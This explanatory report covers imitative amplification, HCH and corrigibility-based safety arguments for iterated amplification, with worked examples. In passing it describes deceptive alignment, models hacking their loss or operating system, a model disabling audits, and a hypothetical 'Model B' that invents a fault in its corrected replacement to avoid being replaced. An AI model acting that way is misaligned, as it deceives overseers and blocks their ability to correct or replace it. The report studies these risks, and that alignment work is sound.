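# Imitative amplification and its limit: what it means for a trained model to approximate HCH

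## Amplification, distillation and HCH

Imitative amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system to answer questions that no single person could answer or check. A person answers questions with help from the current model, the model learns to copy those assisted answers, and the process repeats with the improved model. The method belongs to a family called iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed. He also described an idealized process called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a human can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Proponents of imitative amplification hold that the trained model comes to approximate HCH.

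### The missing training signal

A machine learning system needs a training signal that indicates how well it did. In Go, the rules provide one. For labelling photographs, a person can provide it by doing the task or by marking the system's attempts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks where neither source works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. Nobody can do these jobs alone, so no one person can demonstrate them, and nobody can take in enough of the situation to judge a system's attempt. The economy's later performance could serve as a signal, but learning from it would be very slow because it takes years to arrive. In practice, developers use something easier to measure. For example, they might use user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society,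 but a system that optimizes hard for satisfaction may learn to manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of tuning language models, faces the same difficulty. People judge a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the ones they like. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), this feedback becomes unreliable once models surpass the people supervising them, and can then reward behaviour that only looks correct. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) gives misleading information and sycophancy as examples. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

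Amplification keeps the human as the source of the training signal and gives the human help. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that a person who cannot do a whole task can still identify smaller parts of it, and can do very small instances of it unaided. For example, someone who has to defend a collection of servers and routers can ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two kinds of attack might interact. After many further divisions, a question might be whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, which a person can answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* still lists how many real tasks can be broken down this way as an open problem in October 2026.

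### The training loop

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines the amplification operator, Amp(M), as the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to a model M. H reads the question, asks M smaller questions (subquestions), reads the replies and writes an answer. In the version Christiano and colleagues built, H asks a fixed number of subquestions one after another, so later ones can depend on earlier replies.

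Amp(M) is slow, since every answer takes a person's time and several calls to the model. Distillation means training a fast model to reproduce the behaviour of a slower amplified system. For imitative amplification this is ordinary supervised learning: the model sees a question together with the answer that Amp(M) gave, and learns to predict the answer. It does not see the subquestions. Imitative amplification, in Hubinger's definition, is the procedure of repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). Starting from an untrained model M0, the loop runs:

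- M1 learns to imitate Amp(M0)
- M2 learns to imitate Amp(M1)
- in general, M(n+1) learns to imitate Amp(Mn)

In the first round, M0 produces noise, so it can't help H. One reader raised this problem about the pseudocode in Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, and another replied that a human can ignore useless assistants. Amp(M0) therefore amounts to H working alone, and M1 learns to copy what H can do unaided, which makes the assistants useful from the second round on.

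Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, in which a neural network suggests moves. A search procedure amplifies the network by calling it many times to find better moves than it would pick by itself, and training distils the search by teaching the network to predict the moves the search chose. But the rules of Go determine who won, whereas amplification has no such external standard, so what counts as a good answer depends on how H splits questions and combines the replies.

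Christiano and colleagues require only that several copies of the model, coordinated by H, do somewhat better than one copy alone, so H does not need to be a brilliant manager. Distillation loses some of this gain, since the distilled model is usually a little worse than the amplified system it imitates. Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* states that if amplification adds an amount *a* to the system's ability and distillation loses an amount *d*, a round is useful only when *a* is greater than *d*.

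The numbered rounds are partly meant to make the process easier to explain. In a comment that Nguyen reproduces, Christiano says that iteration should run in parallel with training, so the model's training target changes as the model improves. A person doesn't have to handle every question, because Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict H's choices and use it to generate the training data. Christiano prefers a form of distillation in which the model maximizes the overseer's approval instead of copying the overseer's answers.

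### Summing eight numbers

Suppose a human has time for only one addition per question. She adds two numbers directly. If the list is longer, she cuts it in half, asks the model for the sum of each half, and adds the two replies. If the replies are useless, she writes a question mark. We want the sum of 7, 2, 5, 1, 8, 3, 6 and 4.

| Question | Round 1: human with M0 | Round 2: human with M1 | After round 2: human with M2 |
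|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 2 | Adds them herself: 9 | Adds them herself: 9 | Adds them herself: 9 |
| 7 + 2 + 5 + 1 | Asks for 7 + 2 and 5 + 1, gets gibberish, writes "?" | Asks for 7 + 2 and 5 + 1, gets 9 and 6, answers 15 | Gets 9 and 6, answers 15 |
| All eight numbers | Asks for each half, gets gibberish, writes "?" | Asks for each half, gets "?" twice, writes "?" | Asks for each half, gets 15 and 21, answers 36 |

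M1 trains on the answers from round 1 and learns to add pairs and to return a question mark for anything longer. M2 trains on the answers from round 2 and learns to sum four numbers directly. The human still does a single addition per question, but with M2's help she can now answer the question about eight numbers. One more distillation gives M3, which returns 36 directly. As long as every copy is perfect, each round doubles the length of list that the model can handle.

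The system reached 36 by combining the human's method of splitting and adding with what earlier models had learned, and nobody gave it the number. The training questions must include pairs and fours as well as eights, or the model never learns the smaller sums that make up the larger ones.

M2's training data also didn't show the list being cut in half. It paired "7 + 2 + 5 + 1" with "15", so M2 may have learned to add from left to right, or to use a method no person would recognize as addition. Christiano and colleagues expect this. They treat the decomposition as a temporary aid that training discards, and they consider the model's freedom to use another method an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than treating it as a whole.

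One of the tasks in their experiments is close to this example. The model has to add up a function's values over every six-digit binary string that fits a pattern with blanks. A short hand-written program stands in for H. It fills the first blank with 0, then with 1, asks for the total in each case, and adds the two totals.

### HCH

Christiano published the definition of HCH on 29 January 2016. The copy on the forum LessWrong, *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), is under his username, paulfchristiano. He asks the reader to imagine a human, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had that same machine. The definition is deliberately circular, and unrolling it gives a tree.

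Hugh sits at the top of the tree with the original question. Whenever he asks the machine a subquestion, a branch opens to another Hugh, who sees only that subquestion. This Hugh can answer at once or ask subquestions of his own, which open further branches. Each Hugh combines the answers he receives and passes his own answer up, until the top Hugh replies. Answers are assumed to arrive instantly for the Hugh who asks, however much work went on below him. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the non-profit Ought, explains that if the calls took real time, the whole tree would have to finish within the minutes that the top human has. The taxonomy starts from a human with fifteen minutes and a limit on the total number of calls to further humans, and obtains HCH by removing the limit on calls.

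One reader of Christiano's post asked how the recursion ends, since if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the simulated Hugh will ask his machine too. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that some ways of using the machine do fail like this. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the recursion never ends and nobody does any work. But if he answers what he can and splits only what he cannot, he has a good chance of reaching questions small enough to answer. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that he could prove it from three lemmas and ask for each lemma separately. The Hugh who receives a lemma might split it again, until a later Hugh receives a piece he can prove directly.

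Nobody could run a large tree of this kind. In the same discussion, a reader proposed ten levels, with ten queries and one day of thinking for each human. If every Hugh above the bottom level uses all his queries, the tree takes about 1.1 billion days of work, or roughly three million years for one person. Christiano guessed that this tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if its members could also pass pointers to data. He added that most people are less optimistic.

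Christiano values HCH as a definition. In his post, he calls it the best way he knows to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he grants that it has plenty of problems. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* describes the goal as capturing what a person would think about a topic after thinking about it for an arbitrarily long time. Zhu also distinguishes the tree just described, which he calls weak HCH, from strong HCH, where the humans can message one another directly and share an external memory. Most writers use "HCH" to mean the weak version, as this report does.

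A fixed point of amplification is a model M that amplification leaves unchanged, meaning that a human consulting M gives the same answers as M alone. Hubinger identifies the fixed point with HCH and takes it to be the limit of imitative amplification. This report tests that claim later.

### The tree, the amplification step and the distilled model

Zhu's FAQ calls the relation between HCH and the agents that training produces "very commonly misunderstood". The eight numbers make it easier to tell them apart, because the reader can count the people involved.

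HCH consists only of humans, with no model. To sum the eight numbers, it uses seven humans: one at the top, two who each sum four numbers, and four who each add a pair. The tree goes as deep as the question requires. HCH exists only as a definition, and no stage of training runs it.

Amp(M2) is one level deep, with one human who consults the model M2 twice. M2 takes in four numbers and outputs a sum, without consulting a human or any assistants. Christiano and colleagues stress that each iteration performs only one step of decomposition. The tree gets deeper over the rounds because M2 learned from a human who could consult M1, and M1 learned from a human who in effect had no assistant.

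M3, the distilled model, contains no human when it runs. People shaped its training data, but someone who gives it eight numbers gets the output of a neural network and nothing else. Its internal workings need not resemble a tree. Zhu goes further and says that no agent in the whole process ever thinks in a way that resembles HCH, and that the nearest likeness appears during amplification, when copies of the agent share out a task. (He also pictures an AI assistant in each box of the tree where Christiano's definition has a human. The original definition is the one in use here.)

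So the claim that M3 approximates HCH means that the two should give the same answer, or nearly the same, when asked the same question. Someone can believe this about the sum of eight numbers without knowing how M3 adds them.

Christiano anticipated that a real predictor would fall short of the ideal, and he called the result HCHᴾ. For a prediction algorithm P, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He warns that this is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH, P makes one guess about the output of the ideal tree. With HCHᴾ, the human at every level consults P's guesses, so an error in a guess can change what the human says, and P then has to predict the changed answer. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general, but it is easier to implement. By definition, it can be no more capable than P. He wrote that he did not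 know whether it would match P, though his intuition was that it probably would not.

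## The view that a known limit makes a good safety target

Christiano expected any real predictor to fall short of HCH, but he still used HCH to describe the target for a safe system. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended this approach more formally, arguing that it helps to know what a perfectly trained model would be, even if nobody ever trains one.

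### A precise stand-in for a person's judgment

In 2016 Christiano valued HCH as a precise definition of "enlightened judgment". A looser description, such as what a person would conclude after thinking hard, makes a poor training target because it doesn't specify how long the person thinks, what she may look up or whom she may ask. Once someone has chosen the human and her working conditions, HCH's recursive definition determines most of the rest.

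Christiano had already tried a similar definition for what he called "considered judgment", which *Epistemology of HCH* quotes. It has the same recursive form, with an oracle in place of the machine. He has a few days for each question and can use reasoning, programming, experiments and conversation.

The definition of HCH doesn't always determine a single answer. One reader of Christiano's HCH post pointed out that the machine might return a text that brainwashes the human into giving that same text as his own answer, and this would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that if the chain of questions never has to end, specifying the human leaves a class of solutions, and someone would have to rule out the bad ones. Summing eight numbers avoids this problem because the lists get shorter until a human adds a pair unaided.

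It is also hard to say whether HCH gets enlightened judgment right. *Epistemology of HCH* points out that we have no considered judgments "in the wild" to check it against, since nobody has a record of what a person would think after ideal reflection. So HCH is better understood as a proposal about what "enlightened judgment" should mean, which people can compare with their intuitions.

Christiano also used HCH as a standard for judging alignment. He wrote that, in the best case, a system such as HCHᴾ would stay aligned with the human's enlightened judgment, for example "as evaluated by HCH", at least when the human is suitably prudent and wise.

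### Outer aligned at optimum

Hubinger's argument concerns loss functions, the formulas that score a model during training, with lower scores being better. Outer alignment is the question of whether we would like a model that really tried to do well on that formula. An earlier definition, which Hubinger helped write, required the loss to be aligned with the intended goal. Read strictly, this could mean that the loss must match the goal exactly, up to constants, which he thinks is nearly impossible. He therefore asks only whether we would like the models that score best.

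Let 𝓜 be the set of all functions from inputs to outputs, and let L be a loss that assigns a number L(M) to each model M in 𝓜. Let ℓ* be the lowest value of L(M) over 𝓜. Then L is outer aligned at optimum if every model M with L(M) = ℓ* is trying to do what we want.

The condition covers every such model because several models may tie for the best score, and training might find any of them. The word "trying" allows for honest mistakes. A reader asked why Hubinger needed it, since a perfect model would surely do what we want. Hubinger replied that he would call HCH aligned even though it still has benign failures. For example, if the human in the tree adds 7 and 2 and gets 8, a perfect imitation of her also gets 8.

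The safety of a trained model depends on its architecture and on which kinds of model the training process tends to find, as well as on its loss. Hubinger still defends judging a loss by itself, arguing that a good loss stays useful as machine learning advances. Researchers have become steadily better at training image classifiers, for example, but a plan to use one plain type of network for them soon went out of date. Imitative amplification is a language modelling problem, so he expects general progress in language modelling to carry over to it.

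### From a perfect score to a tree of humans

In imitative amplification, the loss measures the difference between M's answer and the answer of a human who consults M. Suppose that M scores perfectly on every possible question. Hubinger's argument then runs as follows:

1. M and Amp(M) give the same answers, so M is a fixed point of amplification.
2. Amp(M) is a human consulting M. We can replace the M she consults with another human consulting M, since the answers are the same, and repeat this at every level.
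3. The result is HCH, which contains only humans.
4. We choose those humans and their instructions, so we can study whether HCH is trying to do what we want.
5. If it is, the loss is outer aligned at optimum.

The example of adding eight numbers shows how little freedom a perfect model has. Suppose M returned a misleading total of 40 instead of 36. The human who consults M about the two halves would get 15 and 21 and write 36, so M would lose points. M could avoid this by also giving wrong totals for the halves, but those would differ from the totals the human gets by consulting M about pairs. When the human is asked to add a pair, she does so without consulting M, so M has to match her totals for the pairs, and every larger sum follows from them.

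Reaching the limit requires a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which Hubinger says would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. The limit is attractive as a target because we can study it before building anything. He thinks nobody knows what a perfect model would look like in rival schemes that reward a model for winning approval or a debate.

In his overview, Hubinger also finds a limit made of humans reassuring because we can control what the humans do. He hopes to use that control to ensure that all the "optimization power" comes from them. He contrasts this with memetic selection, in which ideas spread through the tree because they are good at spreading, whether or not they help answer the question. He suggests, for example, instructing the humans not to carry out arbitrary computer programs by hand, since a program could optimize for goals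 that none of them holds.

### Why a perfect score matters to imperfect models

No practical model reaches ℓ*. Hubinger still cares about it because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people optimize hard for the measure. A loss may produce well-behaved models today and badly behaved ones when stronger systems push the same loss lower. Researchers distinguish four ways this happens. The examples below imagine a school that wants its pupils to understand mathematics and measures this with a test.

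| Kind of failure | How the measure and the goal come apart | Example | If the loss is outer aligned at optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is an imprecise guide, so selecting high scores also selects for error | The top scorer is partly the luckiest guesser | Possible before the optimum, absent at it |
| Extremal | The relation holds for ordinary scores and fails for extreme ones | Some practice improves understanding, but endless drilling on old papers only raises the score | Almost entirely ruled out |
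| Causal | The measure and the goal go together, but raising one does not raise the other | Handing out the answers raises scores and teaches nothing | Almost entirely ruled out |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | A pupil who only wants the certificate learns to cheat | Possible before the optimum, absent at it |

The extreme value of a loss is its minimum, so extremal failure can't occur there if every model at the minimum is aligned. Hubinger treats causal failure in the same way, because every method of reaching a perfect score also achieves the goal.

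Regressional and adversarial failure remain dangers for any model short of the optimum, and both can appear as inner alignment problems. Regressional failure can appear as proxy alignment, where a model pursues something that merely correlated with low loss in training. Adversarial failure can appear as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other aim.

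The guarantee is limited because it applies only at ℓ*, and a model can come extremely close to ℓ* without being aligned. For example, a model that copies HCH exactly except on one question in a million, where it gives a disastrous answer, would have an almost perfect average loss. Hubinger grants that Goodhart failures are "still quite possible", and claims only that they become much less likely. An aligned optimum does remove one particular problem, which is that better training toward a bad optimum eventually leads to a bad model.

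He also uses the optimum to answer a common complaint that imitation treats every question as equally important. Developers can give some questions more weight in the loss, or select the most useful ones for training, and perfect imitation will still get the best score. But this also limits the argument, because we can't use an optimum that is the same under every weighting to predict which questions an imperfect model will get wrong.

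### Harm that the answers don't show

A reader called Ofer argued that no loss function could meet Hubinger's definition. For any model M with a perfect score, let M′ be a copy that first hacks the operating system or commits "mind crimes" (computations that harm minds simulated inside the machine), then gives the same answers as M. M′ also gets a perfect score, so the loss fails, because the definition covers every model with that score. Ofer later added that the argument might not apply if the loss also depended on something other than the model's output.

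Hubinger answered by counting every channel through which a model can affect the world as part of its output. By this standard, M and M′ give different outputs, because M′ also interferes with the operating system. Similarly, if a model exploited a security hole to change its own score, he would call that a failure of outer alignment, because the ways someone can hack a loss are part of the loss's specification.

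That deals with the hacked operating system if the loss scores all those channels, but ordinary imitation training compares only the written answers. It is less clear how the reply helps with mind crimes, because a computation can harm a simulated mind without sending anything out of the machine.

### Whether a tree of humans would be safe

Hubinger called HCH "just a bunch of humans" and was sceptical of arguments that it might be misaligned. Another reader replied that human society is also a bunch of humans, and it often does things no single intelligent person would decide to do. If the comparison holds, HCH could be dangerous in ways we can't predict by studying its members individually. Hubinger considered HCH's alignment a complicated question and asked readers who strongly disagreed with him to take it as given that HCH is aligned. In the overview, he writes that HCH's alignment depends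 heavily on which humans take part and what policy they follow, and he accepts that they might follow a misaligned policy by accident or on purpose.

Critics also objected to Hubinger's instruction against running arbitrary programs. The researcher William Saunders had described how an "attack" could spread through a tree when one human reads a text that corrupts him, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a piece of blackmail, and passes it on to others. One precaution is to show each human too little text to contain an attack, but then no human can understand much of the task. The critics doubted that such a tree could do complex work unless its members mechanically carried out a program, which is what Hubinger wanted to forbid.

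He replied that this was an objection to HCH's capability, not its alignment. He also thought the humans would generally need to see more text at once, and doubted that the restricted version could do very much. Showing them more text gives up the protection against corrupting texts, so the instructions would have to deal with those texts in some other way.

Saunders also warned that the humans might search through large numbers of possible texts for the one that would win the most approval. Even though the tree is made of humans, this search can find texts that manipulate the people who read them. The instructions would therefore have to forbid this kind of search too, and Saunders worried that many problems can't be solved without it. He agreed that imitative amplification is more likely to be safe than the alternatives when the problem is split up in a way that avoids such search.

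### A tree that only does arithmetic

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, asked whether the claim that HCH is aligned becomes empty if we set capability aside. We could instruct every human in HCH to refuse anything except simple arithmetic. The tree would then sum our eight numbers and do nothing else, so it would be trivially aligned and almost useless. The claim therefore needs to include some level of capability.

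Hubinger accepted the point and restated his claim. He thinks an HCH made of actual humans who are given careful instructions is more likely to be too weak to compete with other AI systems than to be misaligned. He preferred to discuss HCH for a specific human rather than HCH at a specific level of capability, because nobody knows what strange instructions a given level might require.

Christiano described the same tension in 2016. A more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests. He left open whether a prudent human could make the system capable and still have it reflect her interests.

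Hubinger also rejects doing nothing as a safety proposal because, although safe, it doesn't help. He then asks whether HCH could do the work people want from advanced AI. If some tasks need flashes of intuition that a tree of humans can't reproduce, a model trained by imitative amplification will fail at those tasks however closely it approximates HCH. So a known limit is useful only once someone has specified the humans, their instructions and the work they can do under those instructions.

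### What counts as optimal

Lukas Finnveden's *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* points out that defining optimal performance requires both a loss function and a distribution of data. A model that memorizes the answers to a finite set of questions gets a perfect score on that set but may give any answer to other questions. Hubinger's standard, which Finnveden quotes, requires a model to have optimal loss "on all data points that it ever encounters". But people stop labelling answers when training ends, so the questions the model encounters later have no recorded right answer.

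When a person supplies the training answers, Finnveden defines the right answer to a question as what that person would have said if asked. Since people don't always answer the same way, this is a probability distribution over answers. The definition works well for imitative amplification but is harder to apply to GPT-3, an early large language model that learned to predict internet text. Given the words "Hi I'm Lukas and…", GPT-3 has to infer what sort of person is writing and in what setting, and there is no fixed person whose response would define the right answer.

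Finnveden agrees with Hubinger that imitative amplification is outer aligned at optimum. If any change to an answer makes it worse, a perfect model can't work against us. But we can't easily tell whether a model is perfect. A model with aims of its own could do well on all the training and test questions and give wrong answers only once people were using it.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner objects to the starting point, arguing that a loss function does not have to express what we want. He says loss functions "chisel circuits into networks", and a loss could shape a network well even if a perfect score on it would be bad. He also thinks that making an AI care only about its loss may be harder than the whole alignment problem. He doesn't apply his criticism equally to every version of the distinction between inner and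 outer alignment.

Hubinger never claims that a safe model needs an aligned optimum, so Turner's argument doesn't refute him, but it does weaken the reason for focusing so much on the optimum. The Goodhart argument matters most if stronger training keeps moving models towards the lowest possible loss. If the circuits formed during training determine how a model behaves, the optimum matters less for the models people build.

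### No guarantee for a trained model

Hubinger does not claim that a model trained by imitative amplification is safe. In a later discussion, he said that if all we know about a model is that it seems to behave like a trusted person, it is "clearly not a safe model to amplify", and probably not safe to train in the first place. He is confident about the theoretical case where we amplify the actual person rather than an imitation.

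*Formal inner alignment prospectus* attributes part of the gap to the search for the best model. Even if the objective, the training data and the system's prior assumptions together make the best model an aligned one, the search for it is imperfect, and something inside the system might manipulate that search. Hubinger therefore adds oversight to the training loop. Whenever the target model changes, a human assisted by the model inspects it for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using inputs designed to make it fail and tools that examine its internal workings.

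## The view that safety must be preserved at each step

Hubinger starts from a safe limit and adds oversight because training will fall short of that limit. Christiano's case for iterated amplification depends mostly on oversight. He wants every model in the series to be safe, so that people can stop at any round and still have a system that is trying to help them. HCH matters less to this argument, where it serves as a proof of concept. If a tree of humans could be both powerful and well-intentioned, that would suggest that adding more assistants can increase ability without changing the aim, though it would not show that any particular trained model has that aim.

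### An induction over training rounds

A proof by induction shows that a claim holds in the first case, and that whenever it holds in one case it also holds in the next. Christiano's argument has this form, with training rounds as the cases. The claim is that the model is aligned, which he defined in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan as trying to do what you want it to do. The steps are:

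1. The starting model is trying to help, and it is too weak to do anything dangerous that its overseer would fail to recognize. (The overseer is the human, usually assisted by models, who produces or checks the training signal.)
2. Suppose the current model, Mn, is trying to help. A human working with many copies of Mn is a stronger overseer than Mn alone, and this team is also trying to help.
3. The team trains and inspects the next model, M(n+1). Because M(n+1) is weaker than the team, it can't hide a harmful plan from them.
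4. So M(n+1) is also trying to help, and it can take the place of Mn in step 2.

In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Alex Zhu imagines starting with a question-answering system trained on all of Wikipedia, with a limit on how long it can reflect. He describes each later round as two steps forward in amplification and one step back in distillation. Suppose Mn scores 10 on some scale of ability, the team scores 14 and M(n+1) scores 12. Losing 2 points in distillation makes the new model less useful, but it also leaves the team more capable than the model it has to inspect.

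Amp(M)'s lead over M disappears at the limit Hubinger cares about. At a fixed point, the two give the same answers, even about whether a plan is harmful. A human with M's help would then notice nothing that M alone would miss, so confidence in the model would have to come from the earlier rounds.

Step 2 also needs support, because a group of well-meaning agents can do something none of them wants. In Zhu's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes raising the number of views, and another does this by counting every view three times. A strange but compelling argument might also make many copies of the model behave unpredictably at once. Zhu lists preserving alignment during amplification as an open problem.

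HCH matters most at this step. As Nguyen explains it, the hope is that HCH would keep its members' good intentions because it divides tasks in a way that starts from human reasoning, which people understand and approve of. If that hope fails even for an ideal tree of humans, it's hard to see why a human with a few imperfect models should do better.

### Reward and inspection instead of pure imitation

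Zhu says people often mistake Christiano's agenda for repeated imitation alone, which is roughly what Hubinger later called imitative amplification. Zhu thinks this account describes how the models become more capable but leaves out what keeps them safe. Christiano had asked Zhu to correct serious errors in earlier drafts, and endorsed the published FAQ as a reasonable representation of his own views.

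The imaginary questioner in Zhu's FAQ worries that imitation will lose fine details, and that this loss may be tolerable after one round but not after a hundred. Zhu agrees, and gives imitation the smaller role of getting the new model started. He expects most of the safety to come from semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the amplified team helps to set the reward. The model earns reward by doing a wide range of tasks and by answering questions about why it acted as it did. Red teams also invent situations that might lead it to act against its operators.

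Christiano's comments in Nguyen's document, written in 2019 and published in 2020, support this reading. He preferred a form of distillation in which the model maximizes an overseer's approval. The overseer is a team of humans and AIs, because he thought an unaided human would not understand what the AI was doing at all.

A model that does only what its overseer approves of can't use ideas the overseer fails to appreciate. Christiano replied that this isn't a drawback if the model is meant to be weaker than its overseer, because it can defer to the overseer's long-term evaluations. So he thought approval might be acceptable within iterated amplification even if it would be too limiting by itself. But a model trained for approval no longer copies the human's answers, so Hubinger's argument that HCH is the limit doesn't directly apply.

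Thorough inspection takes a lot of resources, so in Zhu's account the team inspects at random and punishes subversion very severely. He compares this to tax audits, which can deter people who expect to get away with cheating. Suppose a subversive act earns the model an extra reward *g* if nobody notices and a penalty *P* if the team catches it, which happens with probability *p*. Subversion lowers the model's expected reward if *pP* is greater than (1 − *p*)*g*. If the team audits 1% of the model's work and catches every subversive act it audits, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain. If the audits catch only half of those acts, it must be more than 199 times the gain.

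The calculation assumes that the model responds to expected reward and that the team can still penalize it later. The second assumption fails if the model uses one unnoticed success to disable the audits.

The team also has to understand the model's reasons. Zhu admits that nothing guarantees that a model's explanations match its actual thinking, but he expects honesty to be the easiest way to earn reward because false explanations tend to fail under detailed questioning. Nguyen describes a stronger requirement called ascription universality. An overseer meets it if the overseer is closer to the truth whenever it disagrees with a sufficiently simpler system. It would then understand that system's plans at least as well as the system does. Christiano reviewed only the first third to half of Nguyen's document, and this passage contains none of his comments. Nobody had shown how to build such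 an overseer, and in 2018 Zhu listed extracting useful information from a model's thinking among the agenda's main open problems.

### Why the preserved property is corrigibility

Suppose a person asks an assistant to check that a project is going well, the assistant delegates the check to another assistant, and this continues for a hundred layers. Zhu agrees that by default the last assistant will have a badly distorted idea of what the person cares about. He writes that the induction should therefore preserve something closer to alignment combined with extreme caution about whether one is aligned, rather than alignment alone. Christiano calls this corrigibility. A corrigible AI keeps its operators informed and in control, and accepts correction.

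Christiano explains in *Corrigibility* (2017) why he expects this property to last. Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences will pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent wants its successor to share the overseer's preferences, even where its own picture of them is wrong. For example, a corrigible assistant may slightly misjudge how much risk its user will take with her savings, but it still knows that she would want the next assistant to get this right, so it asks her and helps correct the mistake.

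If each round adds 1 unit of distortion and nothing removes it, the total reaches 100 units after 100 rounds. If each round also removes half of the distortion it inherits, the total never rises above 2 units. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Christiano. His claim applies only while the distortion is small enough for the agent to remain corrigible. He describes a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that many imperfect starting points lead towards better ones. He compares the series of models to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does little harm, instead of along a balance beam. In his earlier work on amplification he had argued for preserving "benignity", or acting in accordance with our preferences, but he now thought he should have argued for corrigibility.

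The basin depends on why the agent accepts correction. An agent that accepts it only to serve long-term values it shares with its overseer has a reason to resist if its version of those values is slightly wrong, and the two then become adversaries. Christiano therefore wants an "act-based" agent, which considers the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference to be able to correct it. Such an agent turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to. It can also plan far ahead if the overseer wants that. Christiano thinks an agent needs only a rough understanding of people to predict that they don't want it to lie to them, and that smarter agents can predict this more easily.

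All this is an argument, and Christiano warned at the start of the post that it was rambling. Zhu reports that Christiano accepted that corrigibility might not be safely learnable or might not be robust, in which case he would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda. Experiments have not settled the matter either. Max Harms, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that essentially no empirical work had tested his version of the idea.

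The basin also protects only against gradual drift. If every round had a 1% chance of a sudden failure that destroyed corrigibility, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one would be about 37%. Christiano grants in *Corrigibility* that learned corrigibility doesn't protect against failures of reliability. His agenda needs other safeguards against those, such as checks on inputs that training didn't cover and reliability amplification, which combines several unreliable answers into one that fails less often.

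Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a different worry, that an AI might seem corrigible while less intelligent than people, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle at a higher level of intelligence. He therefore didn't want to rely on corrigibility unless people could formalize it and check it themselves. Christiano disagreed because he expected corrigibility to influence how the AI reasons, without being a principle it explicitly considers. They disagreed partly about how training would build corrigibility into a model, and Christiano stated what he expected without demonstrating it. He gave about a 50% chance that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems.

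### A model can match HCH and still be unsafe

Corrigibility and agreement with HCH are different standards. Suppose a water company asks two models the same 10,000 questions, that we somehow know how HCH would answer each one, and that this HCH is honest and corrigible.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that match HCH | 7,000 (70%) | 9,999 (99.99%) |
| Where it differs | It forecasts demand by an unfamiliar method, and some forecasts are worse | The company asks whether it should replace B with a corrected model |
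| What it does there | It explains its method and its doubts, and helps engineers to correct it | It invents a dangerous fault in the corrected model so that the company keeps B |

Model A is far from HCH but still corrigible. This fits Zhu's FAQ, which tells readers to expect an assistant to reason in ways they approve of, not to reach the conclusions they would reach. Model B is much closer to HCH on average, but the one answer on which it differs from HCH prevents the company from correcting it.

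The difference matters more in the next training round. If a human consults A about a new model, A gives an imperfect but honest assessment, and the human can ask where it is uncertain. B may lie again, and the new model's training would then depend on that lie.

Model A could still do serious damage while trying to help, for example by making a bad forecast that leaves a town without water. Christiano says in his comments in Nguyen's document that iterated amplification isn't really intended to avoid catastrophic mistakes, only intentional catastrophic actions. People can reduce the remaining danger by making a well-intentioned model more competent, or by keeping it away from work where its mistakes would be catastrophic.

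### Armstrong's objections

Stuart Armstrong's *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) argues that "preserving alignment" isn't a valid concept, because whether an AI is aligned depends on its tasks and powers. A spam filter, for example, is aligned only as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. Armstrong accepts that some process could probably ensure that, if one model is aligned on its tasks using the policies available to it, the next model is also aligned on those tasks using those policies. But people will give the next model larger tasks and more policies to choose from, so it must be aligned under those conditions too. He considers how to ensure this a completely different and much harder question.

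Dividing up the work makes this worse, because an assistant may not know enough about the larger task. Armstrong imagines an AI that is driving someone to an important meeting and encounters a pigeon in the road. How bad it would be to run the bird over depends on whether it is a common city pigeon or the last male passenger pigeon. Giving every assistant the full context would defeat the purpose of dividing up the work. Specifying every possible trade-off in advance would be as hard as building a fully aligned AI.

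Wei Dai replied that Armstrong had relied mainly on Cotra's summary, which left out corrigibility. In Christiano's scheme, each model tries to help the user and keep the user in control, and that aim can stay the same while the tasks change. A corrigible driver doesn't need to know everything about pigeons if it can recognize that it is unsure and ask. But Dai cautioned that the scheme wouldn't work with a religious fanatic, because the human in it has to be corrigible too. He added that corrigibility might seem easier to learn than values only because people hadn't yet looked at it closely.

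Armstrong remained doubtful, partly because corrigibility doesn't resolve contradictions in what people want. Christiano said he saw many possible concerns with his use of corrigibility, but didn't see why inconsistent values in particular would be a problem.

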